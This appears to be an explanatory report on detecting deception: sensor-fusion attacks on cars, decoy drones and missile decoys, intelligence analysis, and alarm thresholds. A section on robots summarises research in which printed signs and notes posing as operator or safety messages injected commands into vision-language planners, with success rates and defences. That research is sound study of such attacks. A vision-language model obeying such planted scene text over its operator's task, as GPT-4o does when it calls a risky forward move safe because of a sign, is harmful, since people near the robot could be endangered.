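Sensor fusion helps when an attack affects only one sensor, but the system then needs a way to resolve the disagreement. An attacker who fools one of two sensors can stop a car that brakes when either sensor reports an object, or hide a pedestrian from a car that brakes only when both do.

Many systems use a neural network that has learned how much weight to give each sensor, and attackers can exploit this weighting. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that changed only the lidar data, placing false points where the lidar would dominate the combined result. FusionRipper, the attack on combined positioning, sent false GPS signals at moments when they could override more reliable sensors. Other researchers used a single physical object to deceive both camera and lidar.

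A mirror can produce a believable lidar object with nothing to match it in the camera image, so *Seeing is Deceiving* challenges the assumption, common in fusion checks, that disagreement between sensors is rare and a sign of spoofing. Sensors also disagree in ordinary conditions, because cameras work poorly at night and lidar works poorly in fog. The system therefore can't always distrust the sensor that reports something the other missed.

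There is little evidence on how well sensor fusion resists attacks. Zhang and colleagues examined 59 attacks on object detection or positioning and found that researchers had tested only 4 against a system that combines sensors. Many of the other 55 might fail on a real car, but carmakers can't assume that fusion would defeat them.

Other parts of the driving system can also make attacks harder. Tracking software tolerates an occasional missed detection, so an attacker has to keep an object hidden over many frames. A fake object usually has to appear close to the car to cause hard braking, but close objects should produce dense, detailed data, and faking one within 5 m of a modern lidar remains difficult. A sticker on a stop sign may have no effect if the car's map already includes the sign.

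An attack may also fail on real driving software because the software doesn't use the component that the attack targets. Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, uses a neural network to predict another vehicle's path only when that vehicle is close and the road has no clear lane markings. It makes no prediction for a parked car. One published attack relied on making a parked car seem about to move, so it might not work on Apollo.

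But a longer chain of software gives small errors more opportunities to grow. Zhang and colleagues delayed the lidar data by one second in a widely used program that combines lidar and camera images. The program then missed a vehicle only 10 m ahead, even though neither sensor had received false data. In another test, an error of less than a metre in the car's own position led the software to predict that another vehicle would accelerate towards it. Both tests were demonstrations on recorded data, so they show possible weaknesses but don't measure how often those weaknesses would cause an accident.

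### Written instructions aimed at robots

Some newer robots use a vision-language model to decide what to do. The model converts camera images and the operator's words into the same kind of internal data and reasons about them together. This lets a robot follow a request such as "put the fruit in the blue basket", but it also lets words on a sign influence the model in much the same way as words from its operator. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) distinguishes placing text where the robot will see it from tampering with the robot's task, which stays the same in this kind of attack.

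Misleading text can also make a model misidentify an object, even if the text contains no command. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a test in which handwritten labels lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26 percentage points. A command can do more harm because it can override what the model has correctly identified.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested this with a small robot vehicle. They parked another vehicle in front of it, so the right decision was to stop, and put up a printed sign telling it to go. The table shows how often two models chose to drive forward in the photographs taken by the vehicle's camera:

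| Position of the sign | GPT-4o | InternVL |
|---|---|---|
| No sign | 4% | 17% |
| On the vehicle ahead | 88% | 54% |
| Beside the route | 93% | 42% |

In one case, GPT-4o's output stated that driving forward could cause a collision, then cited the sign as evidence that doing so was safe. In a flight simulation, a drone always chose a clear roof over one covered in debris. When the researchers put a sign on the debris-covered roof saying that it was safe, the drone flew there in 92% of runs. The researchers used a computer search to find effective wording and appearance for these signs, and simple handmade signs sometimes failed. The attacker also knew the instructions the designers had given the model.

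In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary printed notes could mislead three models. They showed the models photographs of a table with fruit, vegetables and coloured baskets, and asked each to plan a sorting task. Neither a note wishing the reader a nice day nor vague labels such as "Common drop zone" ever caused the intended errors. But notes written as if they came from an operator or a safety system caused them in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, depending on how the researchers worded the task.

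More detailed instructions from the operator didn't always help. Notes meant to change the sorting rule never worked when the operator had only named a basket. When the operator had spelled out the full rule, the notes worked in 38% of trials on Gemini, 20% on GPT-4o and 6% on Qwen3-VL-32B. The researchers suggest that an explicit rule gives the note something to overwrite.

The models also had to explain their plans, and 99.9% of the successful attacks came with an explanation that mentioned the note. The overall success rate therefore depends on two things:

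success rate ≈ share of trials in which the model mentions the note × share of those in which it obeys

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the note | 35.1% | 52.1% | 24.2% |
| Obeys after mentioning it | 76.7% | 56.4% | 20.7% |
| **Attack success, no defence** | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Model told to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second check of the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
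| Text covered before the model sees it | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The second check used the same model in a fresh session to judge whether the plan matched the original command, which adds another use of the model to every decision. Covering the text worked best, but a robot that can't read is of little use for finding the right medicine or warehouse shelf. The notes weren't adapted to any of these defences, so the rates of zero may not hold against an attacker who knows about the defences. All three models are older, and the rates could be quite different for current ones.

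A household robot could use authentication to accept commands only from the people who live there. Burbano and colleagues point out that this wouldn't work on a public street, where a driverless car may need to obey a handwritten sign held by a road worker it has never encountered. They argue that a robot has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its mission and surroundings. Part of that judgement could be made outside the language model. For example, a separate collision check based only on distance could have kept the robot vehicle from driving into the one ahead, despite the sign's instruction.

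## Telling decoys from real drones, vehicles and missiles

A decoy reflects radar, gives off heat and moves like any other object, so an operator can have accurate sensor measurements of it and still be unsure what it is. Military engineers use the term "discrimination" for separating real weapons from everything else their sensors detect. Discrimination is hard because a decoy's builder only needs to copy the features the defender can measure.

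### What a decoy has to copy

For most air defences, the most important feature is the radar echo, whose strength depends on distance and on the target:

received power ∝ radar cross-section ÷ distance⁴

An object's radar cross-section is how large it appears to a radar, which depends on its shape and material as well as its size. Because a radar also measures distance, its operator can calculate the cross-section, so a small foam drone may look too small to be a real weapon. The drone's builders can make it look larger by adding a Luneburg lens, a layered ball that focuses incoming radar waves and reflects them back to the radar. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, reports that this lens lets a Russian decoy called the Parodiya pass for an attack drone on radar.

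Infrared cameras pick up hot engines, microphones pick up their noise, and ordinary cameras show an object's shape. Receivers detect radio emissions, which may include a false identity. Tracking software follows speed, height and route.

A decoy that copies more of these features usually costs more. In early 2023, Russia attached radar reflectors to balloons, which are cheap but drift with the wind. Sutton judges in *Ukraine Decoy UAV* that these tactics were mostly unsuccessful. He also describes a drone made from plastic pipe, with crude wings, a small electric motor and a reflector inside. It can fly a chosen route, but the motor gives off little heat. The Parodiya has a piston engine as well as its lens, and costs more to build. A designer who kept adding features would end up with a real attack drone without its explosives, at close to the full price.

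Decoys are cheaper when the real weapon is easy to imitate. Ukraine protects its Patriot air defence systems with copies made of painted wood, metal and broken equipment. US air defence officers Alexander and Burlison explain in a Modern War Institute article that real Patriot crews strictly limit their radar transmissions, so a copy that transmits nothing is still believable. The copies don't have to look perfect either, because both sides rely on cheap reconnaissance drones that send back poor video.

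### Decoy drones over Ukraine

In its attacks on Ukrainian cities, Russia flies cheap decoys among its Shahed-136s, Iranian-designed drones that explode on their targets. The November 2024 Associated Press investigation *Operation False Target* traces the plan to late 2022. Some of the decoys contained rags or foam.

Estimates of the decoys' share have fallen since then. A person familiar with Russian drone production and a Ukrainian electronics expert had both told the Associated Press that decoys were more than half of the drones. By October 2025, Ukrainian Air Force spokesman Yurii Ihnat put the share at 40%, according to Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, counted 5,131 launches in December, 3,065 of them strike drones. That leaves 40% as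 decoys, close to the 38% that the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, calculated for the same month. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* gives 35 to 40% for large attacks in 2026.

These figures depend on Ukrainian reports. Defenders often can't identify a drone until they have its wreckage, so the split between decoys and strike drones is probably less exact than the totals.

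The most common decoy, the Gerbera, costs $2,000 to $3,000, compared with $50,000 to $70,000 for a Shahed, according to Frontliner. The price of a Shahed is uncertain. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists estimates from $20,000 to $80,000, all based on observations from early in the war.

The decoys add little to the cost of an attack at any of these prices. Sixty Shaheds at $50,000 each cost $3 million, and adding 40 Gerberas at $2,500 each costs another $100,000. The attacker spends about 3% more and gives the defenders two-thirds more targets. Even if a Shahed cost only $20,000, the decoys would add about 8% to the total.

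Defenders mostly can't tell decoys from real drones in flight. Ihnat told the Associated Press that a drone was "just a point on the radar" with a speed, direction and altitude. A soldier who shoots drones down with portable missiles said his unit only learned what was inside them afterwards. Frontliner described the same problem in 2026.

Mixing decoys with strike drones makes interception rates hard to interpret. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung reports that Ukraine intercepted 81% of drones in December 2025 and that 987 got through. If strike drones and decoys got through at the same rate, about 590 of the 987 were strike drones. If all 987 were strike drones, almost a third of the month's strike drones got through.

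Decoys are no longer always harmless. Some carry cameras that show Russia where the air defences are. *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* (Rushton, 2026) reports that Ukraine's military intelligence agency has described an enlarged Gerbera with a 25-kilogram warhead and a range of 1,200 kilometres.

Russia also puts fake parts on real weapons. A few Shaheds have carried air-to-air missiles since late 2025, and others now carry mock-ups, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses*. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, expects every nearby interceptor unit to chase such an important-looking target, which would leave other drones a clearer path.

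### Combining several cues

No single measurement has to settle whether a drone is armed. A defender can start with the odds and update them with each new cue:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the cue if armed ÷ chance of the cue if decoy)

In this invented example, half of the approaching drones are armed, so the odds that any one of them is armed are 1 to 1. An infrared camera detects strong engine heat from 80% of armed drones and 20% of decoys. Radar tracks show that gusts barely disturb 75% of armed drones, which are heavier, but only 25% of decoys. The example assumes that the two cues are independent within each group.

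A drone with both cues has odds of 1 × 4 × 3 = 12 to 1, or a 92% chance of being armed. A drone with neither has odds of 1 × ¼ × ⅓ = 1 to 12, or about an 8% chance. If the cues conflict, the defender learns little. For example, a hot engine and unsteady flight give odds of 4 to 3, or a 57% chance.

Suppose the attacker gives the decoys a larger engine and extra weight, so that they show both cues as often as armed drones do. Each cue then multiplies the odds by 1, so the odds stay even. A defender who doesn't know about the change will still calculate a 92% chance that a drone showing both cues is armed, when the true chance is 50%. The defender now needs a new cue, though the attacker has had to pay for larger engines and more fuel.

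The independence of the cues matters as much as their number. Heat and noise both come from the engine, so a decoy with the right engine copies both, and a defender who multiplies the two ratios counts the same evidence twice. Repeated radar measurements of a Luneburg lens have the same problem, because the lens causes the same error each time.

Watching a target for longer helps if it reveals something new, such as a turn towards a power station, but faster drones leave less time to watch. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day* describes ground radars that can detect targets up to 100 km away. A drone flying straight towards the radar at 180 km/h takes 33 minutes to cover that distance, while a jet-powered drone at 600 km/h takes 10.

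Jet drones also get through more often. Over one week in November 2026, Ukraine shot down 77% of them and neutralised 91% of other drones, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*. Fast drones are also harder to hit, so this gap doesn't measure how hard they are to identify.

### Warheads and balloons in space

Missile defence has the longest record of work on telling decoys from real targets. The United States has pursued defences against ballistic missiles for more than 65 years, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). A long-range missile's engines burn for three to five minutes. Its warhead then coasts through space before re-entering the atmosphere. On a flight from North Korea to the United States, it coasts for 20 to 30 minutes.

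Movement can reveal that a cheap drone is a decoy, but a warhead's movement in space is easy to copy. There is no air to slow anything down, so a balloon that leaves the missile at the same speed and in the same direction as the warhead follows the same path. The attacker can also use antisimulation, which means disguising the warhead as a decoy, for example by putting it inside a balloon. CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* describes another option, releasing many imperfect copies known as traffic decoys. Even without deliberate decoys, the defence has to distinguish the warhead from the booster stage and fuel tanks travelling with it, the JASON scientific advisory panel noted in a summary published by the Federation of American Scientists.

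The US system launches a kill vehicle, which is meant to destroy the warhead by colliding with it. Its infrared sensor records each object as a point of light until one or two seconds before impact, according to Wright (2019), in *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018*. By the time a shape becomes visible, it is too late to choose another target. Wright uses a design for an advanced kill vehicle that can accelerate sideways at four times gravity (4g). In the last second it could move:

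½ × 4g × (1 second)² ≈ 20 metres

The objects may be hundreds of metres or even kilometres apart.

Re-entry, at a height of about 100 km, gives the defence a much better cue, because air slows light objects more than heavy ones:

deceleration = air density × speed² × area × drag coefficient ÷ (2 × mass)

If a 500-kilogram warhead and a 5-kilogram balloon of the same size and shape re-enter the atmosphere together, the balloon initially slows 100 times as sharply. To match the warhead's motion, a decoy needs heat protection and either much more weight for its size or a small rocket to push it down, so a missile can carry fewer decoys of this kind. But the warhead reaches its target less than a minute after re-entry, so the defender's interceptors must be close to whatever they protect.

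Flight tests have not shown that the US missile defense system can tell a warhead from a realistic decoy in space. In two early tests, the kill vehicle flew past a group of objects to observe them, and its sensor couldn't distinguish some of them from the mock warhead. Wright found that later tests left out the difficult decoys and used balloons that looked very different from the warhead. In the first intercept test, in 1999, the balloon appeared about six times as bright as the warhead. The kill vehicle also carried data on how each object should look, which a real attacker would not supply.

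A failed test in July 2000 showed how much the system depended on this information. When the balloon didn't deploy properly, the programme's director, Ronald Kadish, said, "The decoy is not going to look exactly like what we expected," and called this a problem for the system. The kill vehicle then failed to separate from its rocket, so nobody learned how serious the problem would have been.

These tests provide evidence that a kill vehicle can hit a warhead it recognises. But they are a weak test of whether it can tell warheads from decoys, much like testing a classifier on the same recording used to train it.

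The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Countermeasures* (2000) concluded that the planned system would be ineffective against even limited attacks from emerging missile states. Critics objected that the study assumed any country able to build a long-range nuclear missile could also easily design, test and deploy good decoys. The objection is reasonable because a decoy that fails to inflate can help the defence, but a defence also has to work against decoys that inflate properly, and the tests up to 2018 didn't show that it could.

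The American Physical Society reached a similar conclusion in 2025. It expected US capabilities against an attack by one or ten North Korean missiles to remain low for the next 15 years. The two reviews are not completely independent, because one of the society's co-chairs also worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists.

### When to fire at everything

The decision to fire depends on more than whether the target is probably real. If money is the only concern, firing makes sense when:

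chance it is armed × chance the interceptor works × damage if it hits > cost of the interceptor

Suppose an interceptor works 80% of the time. The table shows how likely a drone must be to carry a warhead before firing pays:

| Cost of interceptor | Damage of $500,000 | Damage of $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 2.5% | 0.025% |
| $100,000 | 25% | 0.25% |
| $5 million | never | 12.5% |

In the earlier example, a drone with neither cue still had an 8% chance of being armed. With a $10,000 interceptor, the defender should fire at it anyway, so sorting the drones wouldn't change the decision. With a $100,000 interceptor and $500,000 at stake, the cues are useful because the defender should hold fire when the chance is 8% and shoot when it is 92%.

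UNITED24 Media contrasts a $5 million missile for the Patriot system with a $100,000 Shahed. The comparison shows which side is spending more, which matters in a long war. It doesn't settle whether to fire at a particular drone, because the defender has to weigh the missile's price against the value of what the drone would hit. Firing a $5 million missile would make sense to save a power station if nothing cheaper were available.

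When interceptors are scarce, the loss from firing one at a drone includes the damage it could have prevented later, as well as its price. Frontliner reports that the maker of these Patriot missiles can produce up to 52 a month, while Russia fires more than 100 ballistic missiles at Ukraine. A crew that fires a Patriot at a drone may have none left for a ballistic missile that few other weapons can stop. Decoys exploit this scarcity. Ukraine uses decoy drones too, partly to use up Russia's single-use interceptors, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russians discover Ukraine uses decoy drones, just like them*.

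Holding back interceptors makes most sense when they are scarce, the drone is heading for empty land or a cheaper defence is available. Heavy machine guns and electronic interference are relatively cheap to use, so a defender can try them on every drone in range and save missiles for those that remain.

The armed version of the Gerbera makes holding fire more dangerous. Suppose one in five apparent decoys carried a warhead that would cause $250,000 of damage. Firing at each apparent decoy would then prevent $40,000 of damage on average, enough to justify using the $10,000 interceptor but not the $100,000 one.

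A nuclear warhead can do so much damage that a defender would want to fire at every object that might be one, but interceptors are limited. Ten missiles that each released a warhead and nine convincing balloons would present 100 targets. The United States finished deploying its planned 44 interceptors in 2017.

### Looking for details that do not fit

Air defence crews may have only minutes to decide, but intelligence analysts can often re-examine the evidence. Alexander and Burlison illustrate this with a scene in which a Russian drone crew finds what looks like a Patriot battery. The crew recognises a launcher, a generator and the radar, and attack drones destroy the radar. The next day, a Patriot system in the same area intercepts a missile. Bloggers then review the video and notice that the generator is the wrong type, the interceptors seem to be wooden, and a crew member is calmly driving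 a tow truck towards the wreck.

By then, Russia has wasted time and weapons on the decoy while the real battery kept working or moved away. Ukrainian teams also stay near their decoys to move the equipment around and tend it after a strike, so that activity at the site looks normal.

Checking only for the expected parts is a weak test, because a decoy's builders will have included them. The builders are more likely to get details wrong when they didn't expect anyone to check them. An analyst can look for other things a real target would have, such as the right generator, fresh vehicle tracks or regular fuel deliveries.

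Ryan and Singer (2025), in *The Future of Deception in War*, distinguish deception that increases ambiguity from deception that makes one wrong answer attractive. A swarm of drones that might be armed creates ambiguity. A fake Patriot radar makes a wrong answer attractive because the drone crew hopes the radar is real. They also summarise NATO doctrine, which advises deceivers to reinforce what an opponent already believes because this is easier than changing it. Analysts therefore have reason to recheck evidence that confirms their expectations.

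In a US exercise in March 2024, the simulated enemy left a helicopter landing zone apparently unguarded and moved its air defences to suggest it feared a frontal attack. Aerial reconnaissance made the landing zone look like the best choice, but special forces teams behind enemy lines worked out that the landing zone was a trap. In an article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Herring argues that this success depended on the teams' ingenuity, and that planners need a regular procedure. He recommends turning each inconsistency into a specific request for new intelligence that could confirm or rule out deception.

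### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, developed the best-known procedure of this kind and described it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Analysis of competing hypotheses is meant to stop people from choosing a favourite explanation early and collecting support for it. The analyst:

1. lists all the reasonable explanations, including deception;
2. lists the evidence, including things that should be present but are missing;
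3. marks whether each piece of evidence fits or conflicts with each explanation;
4. sets aside evidence that fits every explanation equally well;
5. favours the explanation with the least evidence against it;
6. checks whether the conclusion depends on one or two items that could be wrong or false.

Applied to the scene with the Patriot decoy, the table might look like this:

| Evidence | Real radar, destroyed | Real radar, still working | Decoy |
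|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher, generator and radar present | fits | fits | fits |
| Wrong type of generator | weak conflict | weak conflict | fits |
| Interceptors seem to be wooden | conflicts | conflicts | fits |
| Patriot interception nearby the next day | conflicts, unless there is a second battery | fits | fits |

The top row contains the evidence that convinced the drone crew, and it doesn't help to choose between the explanations.

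The method is weak when one of the explanations is deception, because a skilful enough deceiver could have produced almost any evidence. Hardly anything counts against "deception", so the analyst may choose it for that reason alone. To avoid this, the analyst has to make the deception explanation specific by stating who is deceiving whom, through which channels, and what the deceiver would have had to fake. A wooden decoy, for example, can't intercept a missile, so the interception must have come from somewhere else. Stech and Elsässer adapted the method to use probabilities, so the analyst must estimate how likely each piece of evidence would be under each explanation.

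Experiments give the method only limited support. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2008), Lehner, Adelman and colleagues found that the method reduced the tendency to favour an initial belief, but only among people without professional experience in analysis.

*Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned the method with colleagues who had not. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its probability estimates were slightly less accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaging them across analysts, reduced the error by 61%.

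Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) studied the written work of 50 analysts and found that those trained in the method didn't follow all its steps. This could explain part of the disappointing result, but it is also a practical problem with the method. None of these experiments tested whether the method helps people detect deception, so the case for using it against decoys depends mostly on its logic. The table is probably more useful for finding what to check next than for calculating an answer.

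### When suspicion hides the truth

Heuer advised analysts not to rule out deception just because they saw no sign of it, since a good deception leaves few signs. But analysts who take this advice too far may dismiss true evidence.

Suppose an analyst thinks an attack is as likely as not. A source that reports an attack 90% of the time when one is coming, and 10% of the time when none is, then sends a warning. If the analyst trusts the source, the chance of an attack rises to 90%. Now suppose the analyst sees a 50% chance that the enemy controls the source and would send the same warning in either case:

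(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.95 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 1.7

The odds are now only 1.7 to 1, a probability of 63%. If the analyst is 90% sure that the enemy controls the source, the warning raises the chance of an attack only from 50% to 52%. If the source is honest, the analyst has almost entirely disregarded a good warning.

In 1941, Stalin received repeated warnings of a German invasion and dismissed many of them as British attempts to draw the Soviet Union into the war. The CIA made a different mistake after Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet intelligence officer, defected in 1964. An earlier defector had predicted that Moscow would send false defectors to discredit him, and some CIA officers treated the gaps and contradictions in Nosenko's story as proof that he was one of them. The agency confined him for more than three years before an internal review concluded that he was genuine. A few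 of the officers involved never accepted that conclusion.

An unexpected radar echo from a drone or the wrong generator at a missile battery is weak evidence of a decoy, because real equipment gets damaged and crews repair it with whatever parts they have. Before treating an oddity as a sign of a decoy, an analyst needs to know how often genuine equipment has it too.

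## False alarms, missed deceptions and where to set the threshold

Like an analyst, an automated detector needs information on how often an oddity occurs in genuine data and how often it occurs under deception. The alarm threshold should also reflect the harm done by false alarms and by misses, which is rarely equal. *Optimal Attack against Cyber-Physical Control Systems with Reactive Attack Mitigation* (2017) describes the trade-off. A detector that is slow to raise alarms misses attacks, while one that is too quick triggers needless countermeasures, which usually make the system perform worse. A drone that wrongly rejects its GPS signal, for example, may abandon a delivery it could have completed.

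### The rule for raising an alarm

The best threshold comes from comparing the expected loss from raising an alarm with the expected loss from staying silent. If p is the base rate, the two losses are in proportion to:

alarm: (1 − p) × chance of the evidence if the signal is genuine × cost of a false alarm

silence: p × chance of the evidence if the signal is deceptive × cost of a miss

An alarm makes sense when silence has the larger expected loss. Rearranging the terms gives the rule:

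chance of the evidence if deceptive ÷ chance of the evidence if genuine > ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The left side is the likelihood ratio, the number by which each cue multiplied the odds that a drone was armed. The right side includes (1 − p) ÷ p, the odds against deception before the evidence arrives. If one input in a thousand is deceptive, those odds are 999 to 1, so the evidence has to be strong. The cost ratio lowers the threshold when a miss would do much more harm than a false alarm.

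The harm from a false alarm or a missed deception is the extra loss it causes compared with making the right decision. If an alarm would come too late to prevent a collision, missing the deception adds little harm, however bad the collision is.

*GNSS Signal Authentication via Power and Distortion Monitoring* applies this method to a GPS receiver. The receiver's designers assigned a penalty of 1 to undetected spoofing and 0.4 to a false alarm, which interrupts navigation. Undetected jamming carried a penalty of up to 0.9, since a jammer has less control over what the receiver reports. The penalty for mistaking spoofing for jamming was only 0.2, because the receiver withholds its position in both cases. The designers also assumed that spoofing was present 5% of the time, to represent a heightened threat.

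With these numbers, a receiver that only had to choose between "spoofed" and "genuine" would need a likelihood ratio of 19 × 0.4 = 7.6 to declare spoofing. If only one window of data in a thousand were spoofed, it would need a ratio of about 400.

How much harm a false alarm or a missed deception does is a judgement that depends on the platform. A delivery van that can navigate by its wheel sensors for a minute loses little from a false alarm, but an aircraft approaching a runway in fog may have to abandon the landing.

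Many researchers avoid choosing costs and a base rate. *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (2025) fixes the false alarm rate and looks for the highest detection rate and shortest delay at that level. *Spoofing Missed-Detection Bounds for PRF GNSS Ranging Authentication Under AWGN Models* (2025) puts the threshold halfway between the average readings for genuine and forged signals, because there is no reason in its case to favour either error.

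A halfway threshold sits roughly where the evidence is equally likely whether the window is deceptive or not, a likelihood ratio of 1. If one window in a thousand is deceptive, that threshold is right only if a miss does 999 times as much harm as a false alarm.

### The curve that trades detection against false alarms

Engineers often use a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots a detector's detection rate against its false alarm rate at every possible threshold. A useless detector gives a diagonal line, because it raises alarms equally often for deceptive and genuine inputs. A good detector's curve bends towards the top left corner, where it would catch every deception without a false alarm. Changing the threshold only moves the detector along its curve, so improving the curve requires better evidence.

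Take a detector that checks one residual at a time, and a false signal that shifts the residual by two standard deviations. The table shows the best threshold if a false alarm costs 0.4 times as much as a miss:

| Base rate | Likelihood ratio needed | Best threshold (standard deviations) | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 93% | 29% |
| 5% | 7.6 | 2.0 | 49% | 2.2% |
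| 0.1% | 400 | 4.0 | 2.3% | 0.003% |

At the best threshold in the bottom row, the detector catches almost no attacks. Lowering the threshold would cause more harm through false alarms than it would prevent by catching more attacks, so this detector is little use against a rare attack unless it can collect more evidence.

The curve also changes with the attack. *GNSS Spoofing Detection in TDD Networks* (2026) describes a detector for mobile networks, which need precise timing. Its false alarm rate stayed between 0.8% and 0.9%. Within five minutes, it caught more than 95% of attacks that shifted the time by at least 0.5 nanoseconds per second. At 0.1 nanoseconds per second, the error grew to only 30 nanoseconds in five minutes, barely more than the noise, and the detection rate was low. A detection rate therefore means little without a description of the attack.

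### Why most alarms are false when deception is rare

Consider a detector with an 87% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate, like the combined power and distortion check in the earlier table of GPS tests. If one window in a thousand is deceptive, 100,000 windows contain:

- 100 deceptive windows, of which 87 trigger an alarm;
- 99,900 genuine windows, of which 999 trigger an alarm.

Only 87 of the 1,086 alarms are real, so about 92% are false, even though the detector makes the right decision in 99% of windows. The absence of an alarm is much more reliable, since only 13 of the 98,914 quiet windows are deceptive.

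An obvious way to reduce the 36 or so false alarms an hour that this detector raises at one test per second is to wait for three alarms in a row. If errors in different windows are independent, the chance that three genuine windows all trigger alarms is:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = one in a million

That is about one false alarm every 280 hours. If one in every thousand groups of three windows is deceptive, 99.8% of the alarms are now real. But the chance of detecting a deception that lasts only three windows falls to 0.87³, or about 66%.

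A longer attack gives the detector more chances to raise consecutive alarms. Over ten windows, the probability of at least three in a row is about 99%. Requiring a run of alarms is therefore a drawback mainly when attacks are brief or a few seconds' delay is dangerous.

### When false alarms come in clusters

The one-in-a-million figure depends on each false alarm having a separate cause. Where GPS errors persist, as they can beside a tall building, a false alarm is more likely to be followed by another.

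If the chance of another false alarm rises to 50% after each one, the probability of three in a row is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25%. This is 2,500 times the earlier figure, and only 21% of the alarms are real. If the chance rises to 80%, the share of real alarms falls to 9%, hardly better than with a single window. The stricter rule still misses a third of the brief attacks.

The false alarms reported in *Spoofing-Resilient LiDAR-GPS Factor Graph Localization with Chimera Authentication* (2023) may have been clustered. The researchers set a false alarm rate of 0.1% per test, which gives a 16.5% chance of at least one false alarm in a three-minute run of 180 independent tests. In 100 simulated runs without spoofing, they counted 15 false alarms in only 9 runs, whereas 15 independent alarms would fall in about 14 runs on average. The numbers are small, but they show why a designer should report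 how false alarms are spread over time as well as how many there are.

Waiting can still help if reflections change faster than the attack. *GNSS Signal Authentication via Power and Distortion Monitoring* points out that a spoofer needs several seconds to take over a receiver gradually. Many windows during that time should look like spoofing, while ordinary reflections should produce only a few.

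### Combining detectors by "any" and by "all"

A platform with several detectors can raise an alarm when any one of them does, or only when all of them do. This table uses the same detection rate, false alarm rate and base rate as before, and assumes that the detectors' errors are independent:

| Rule | Detection | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 87% | 1% | 8% |
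| Either of two | 98% | 2% | 5% |
| Both of two | 76% | 0.01% | 88% |
| At least two of three | 95% | 0.03% | 76% |

Raising an alarm when any detector flags deception catches more deception but includes every detector's false alarms. Requiring all detectors to agree removes most false alarms, but a single detector can block a correct alarm. With three detectors, a majority vote produces fewer false alarms and misses fewer deceptions than one detector.

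Shared causes of error raise the false alarm rate of the "both" rule. If reflections cause half of each detector's false alarms and set off both detectors at once, the rate is about 0.5% instead of 0.01%, and only 13% of the rule's alarms are real. The false alarm rate of the "either" rule does not rise, because two simultaneous false alarms count as one.

Shared misses mainly hurt the "either" rule. If both detectors miss the same slow drifts, adding the second hardly improves on 87%. Two detectors that analyse the same GPS signal are therefore worth less together than one that analyses the signal and one that uses wheel sensors.

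In tests on recordings with many reflections, the power and distortion detector raised false alarms in 0.57% of windows on a single satellite's signal. Its designers calculated that if it tracked up to 20 satellites and required simultaneous alarms on six, it would raise a false alarm only once every 2.5 years, even with ten tests a second. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption, which they stated, that reflections are independent for each satellite.

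That assumption may fail in a narrow street. If reflections disturbed all 20 signals together in one window in 10,000, and gave each signal a 50% chance of a false alarm, at least six would almost always raise alarms in that window. A combined false alarm would then occur about every 17 minutes. The 0.57% figure also leaves out short bursts of low-level jamming that occur in cities, because the designers removed them from the recordings before the test.

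Requiring alarms on several satellites may still lose little detection, since a spoofer has to forge most of the signals anyway.

An attacker can exploit a system whether its alarm requires a detection from any one sensor or from all of them. *Towards a formal notion of impact metric for cyber-physical attacks (full version)* (2018) analyses a surveillance system that raises an alarm if any of three sensors detects an intruder. An attacker can trigger this alarm by faking a detection at one sensor. If the alarm required all three sensors to detect an intruder, an attacker could prevent it by suppressing the detection at one of them.

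Simple votes also discard information, because a reading just below the threshold counts the same as a perfectly normal one. *A Framework for GNSS Spoofing Detection Through Combinations of Metrics* (2021) presents a method for combining any number of measurements while keeping the false alarm rate below a fixed limit. The method reduced the worst-case probability of a miss by more than 70% compared with the usual ways of combining measurements.

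### How people respond to frequent false alarms

Researchers who study alarms distinguish compliance from reliance. *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (Yamani, 2025) uses a smoke detector to explain the difference. Leaving the building when the alarm sounds is compliance, and staying inside when it is silent is reliance.

Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, tested the effects of false alarms and misses on 68 people who monitored simulated drones with advice from a collision-avoidance aid. In one condition, the aid was always right. In the others, it was right 70% of the time, and the researchers varied whether it tended to raise false alarms or miss collisions.

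People complied less with the aid that raised false alarms than with the one that missed collisions. When the aids were silent, people relied less on the one that missed collisions. Both kinds of error reduced trust by similar amounts. According to Yamani, trust grew during the experiment only when the aid was perfect.

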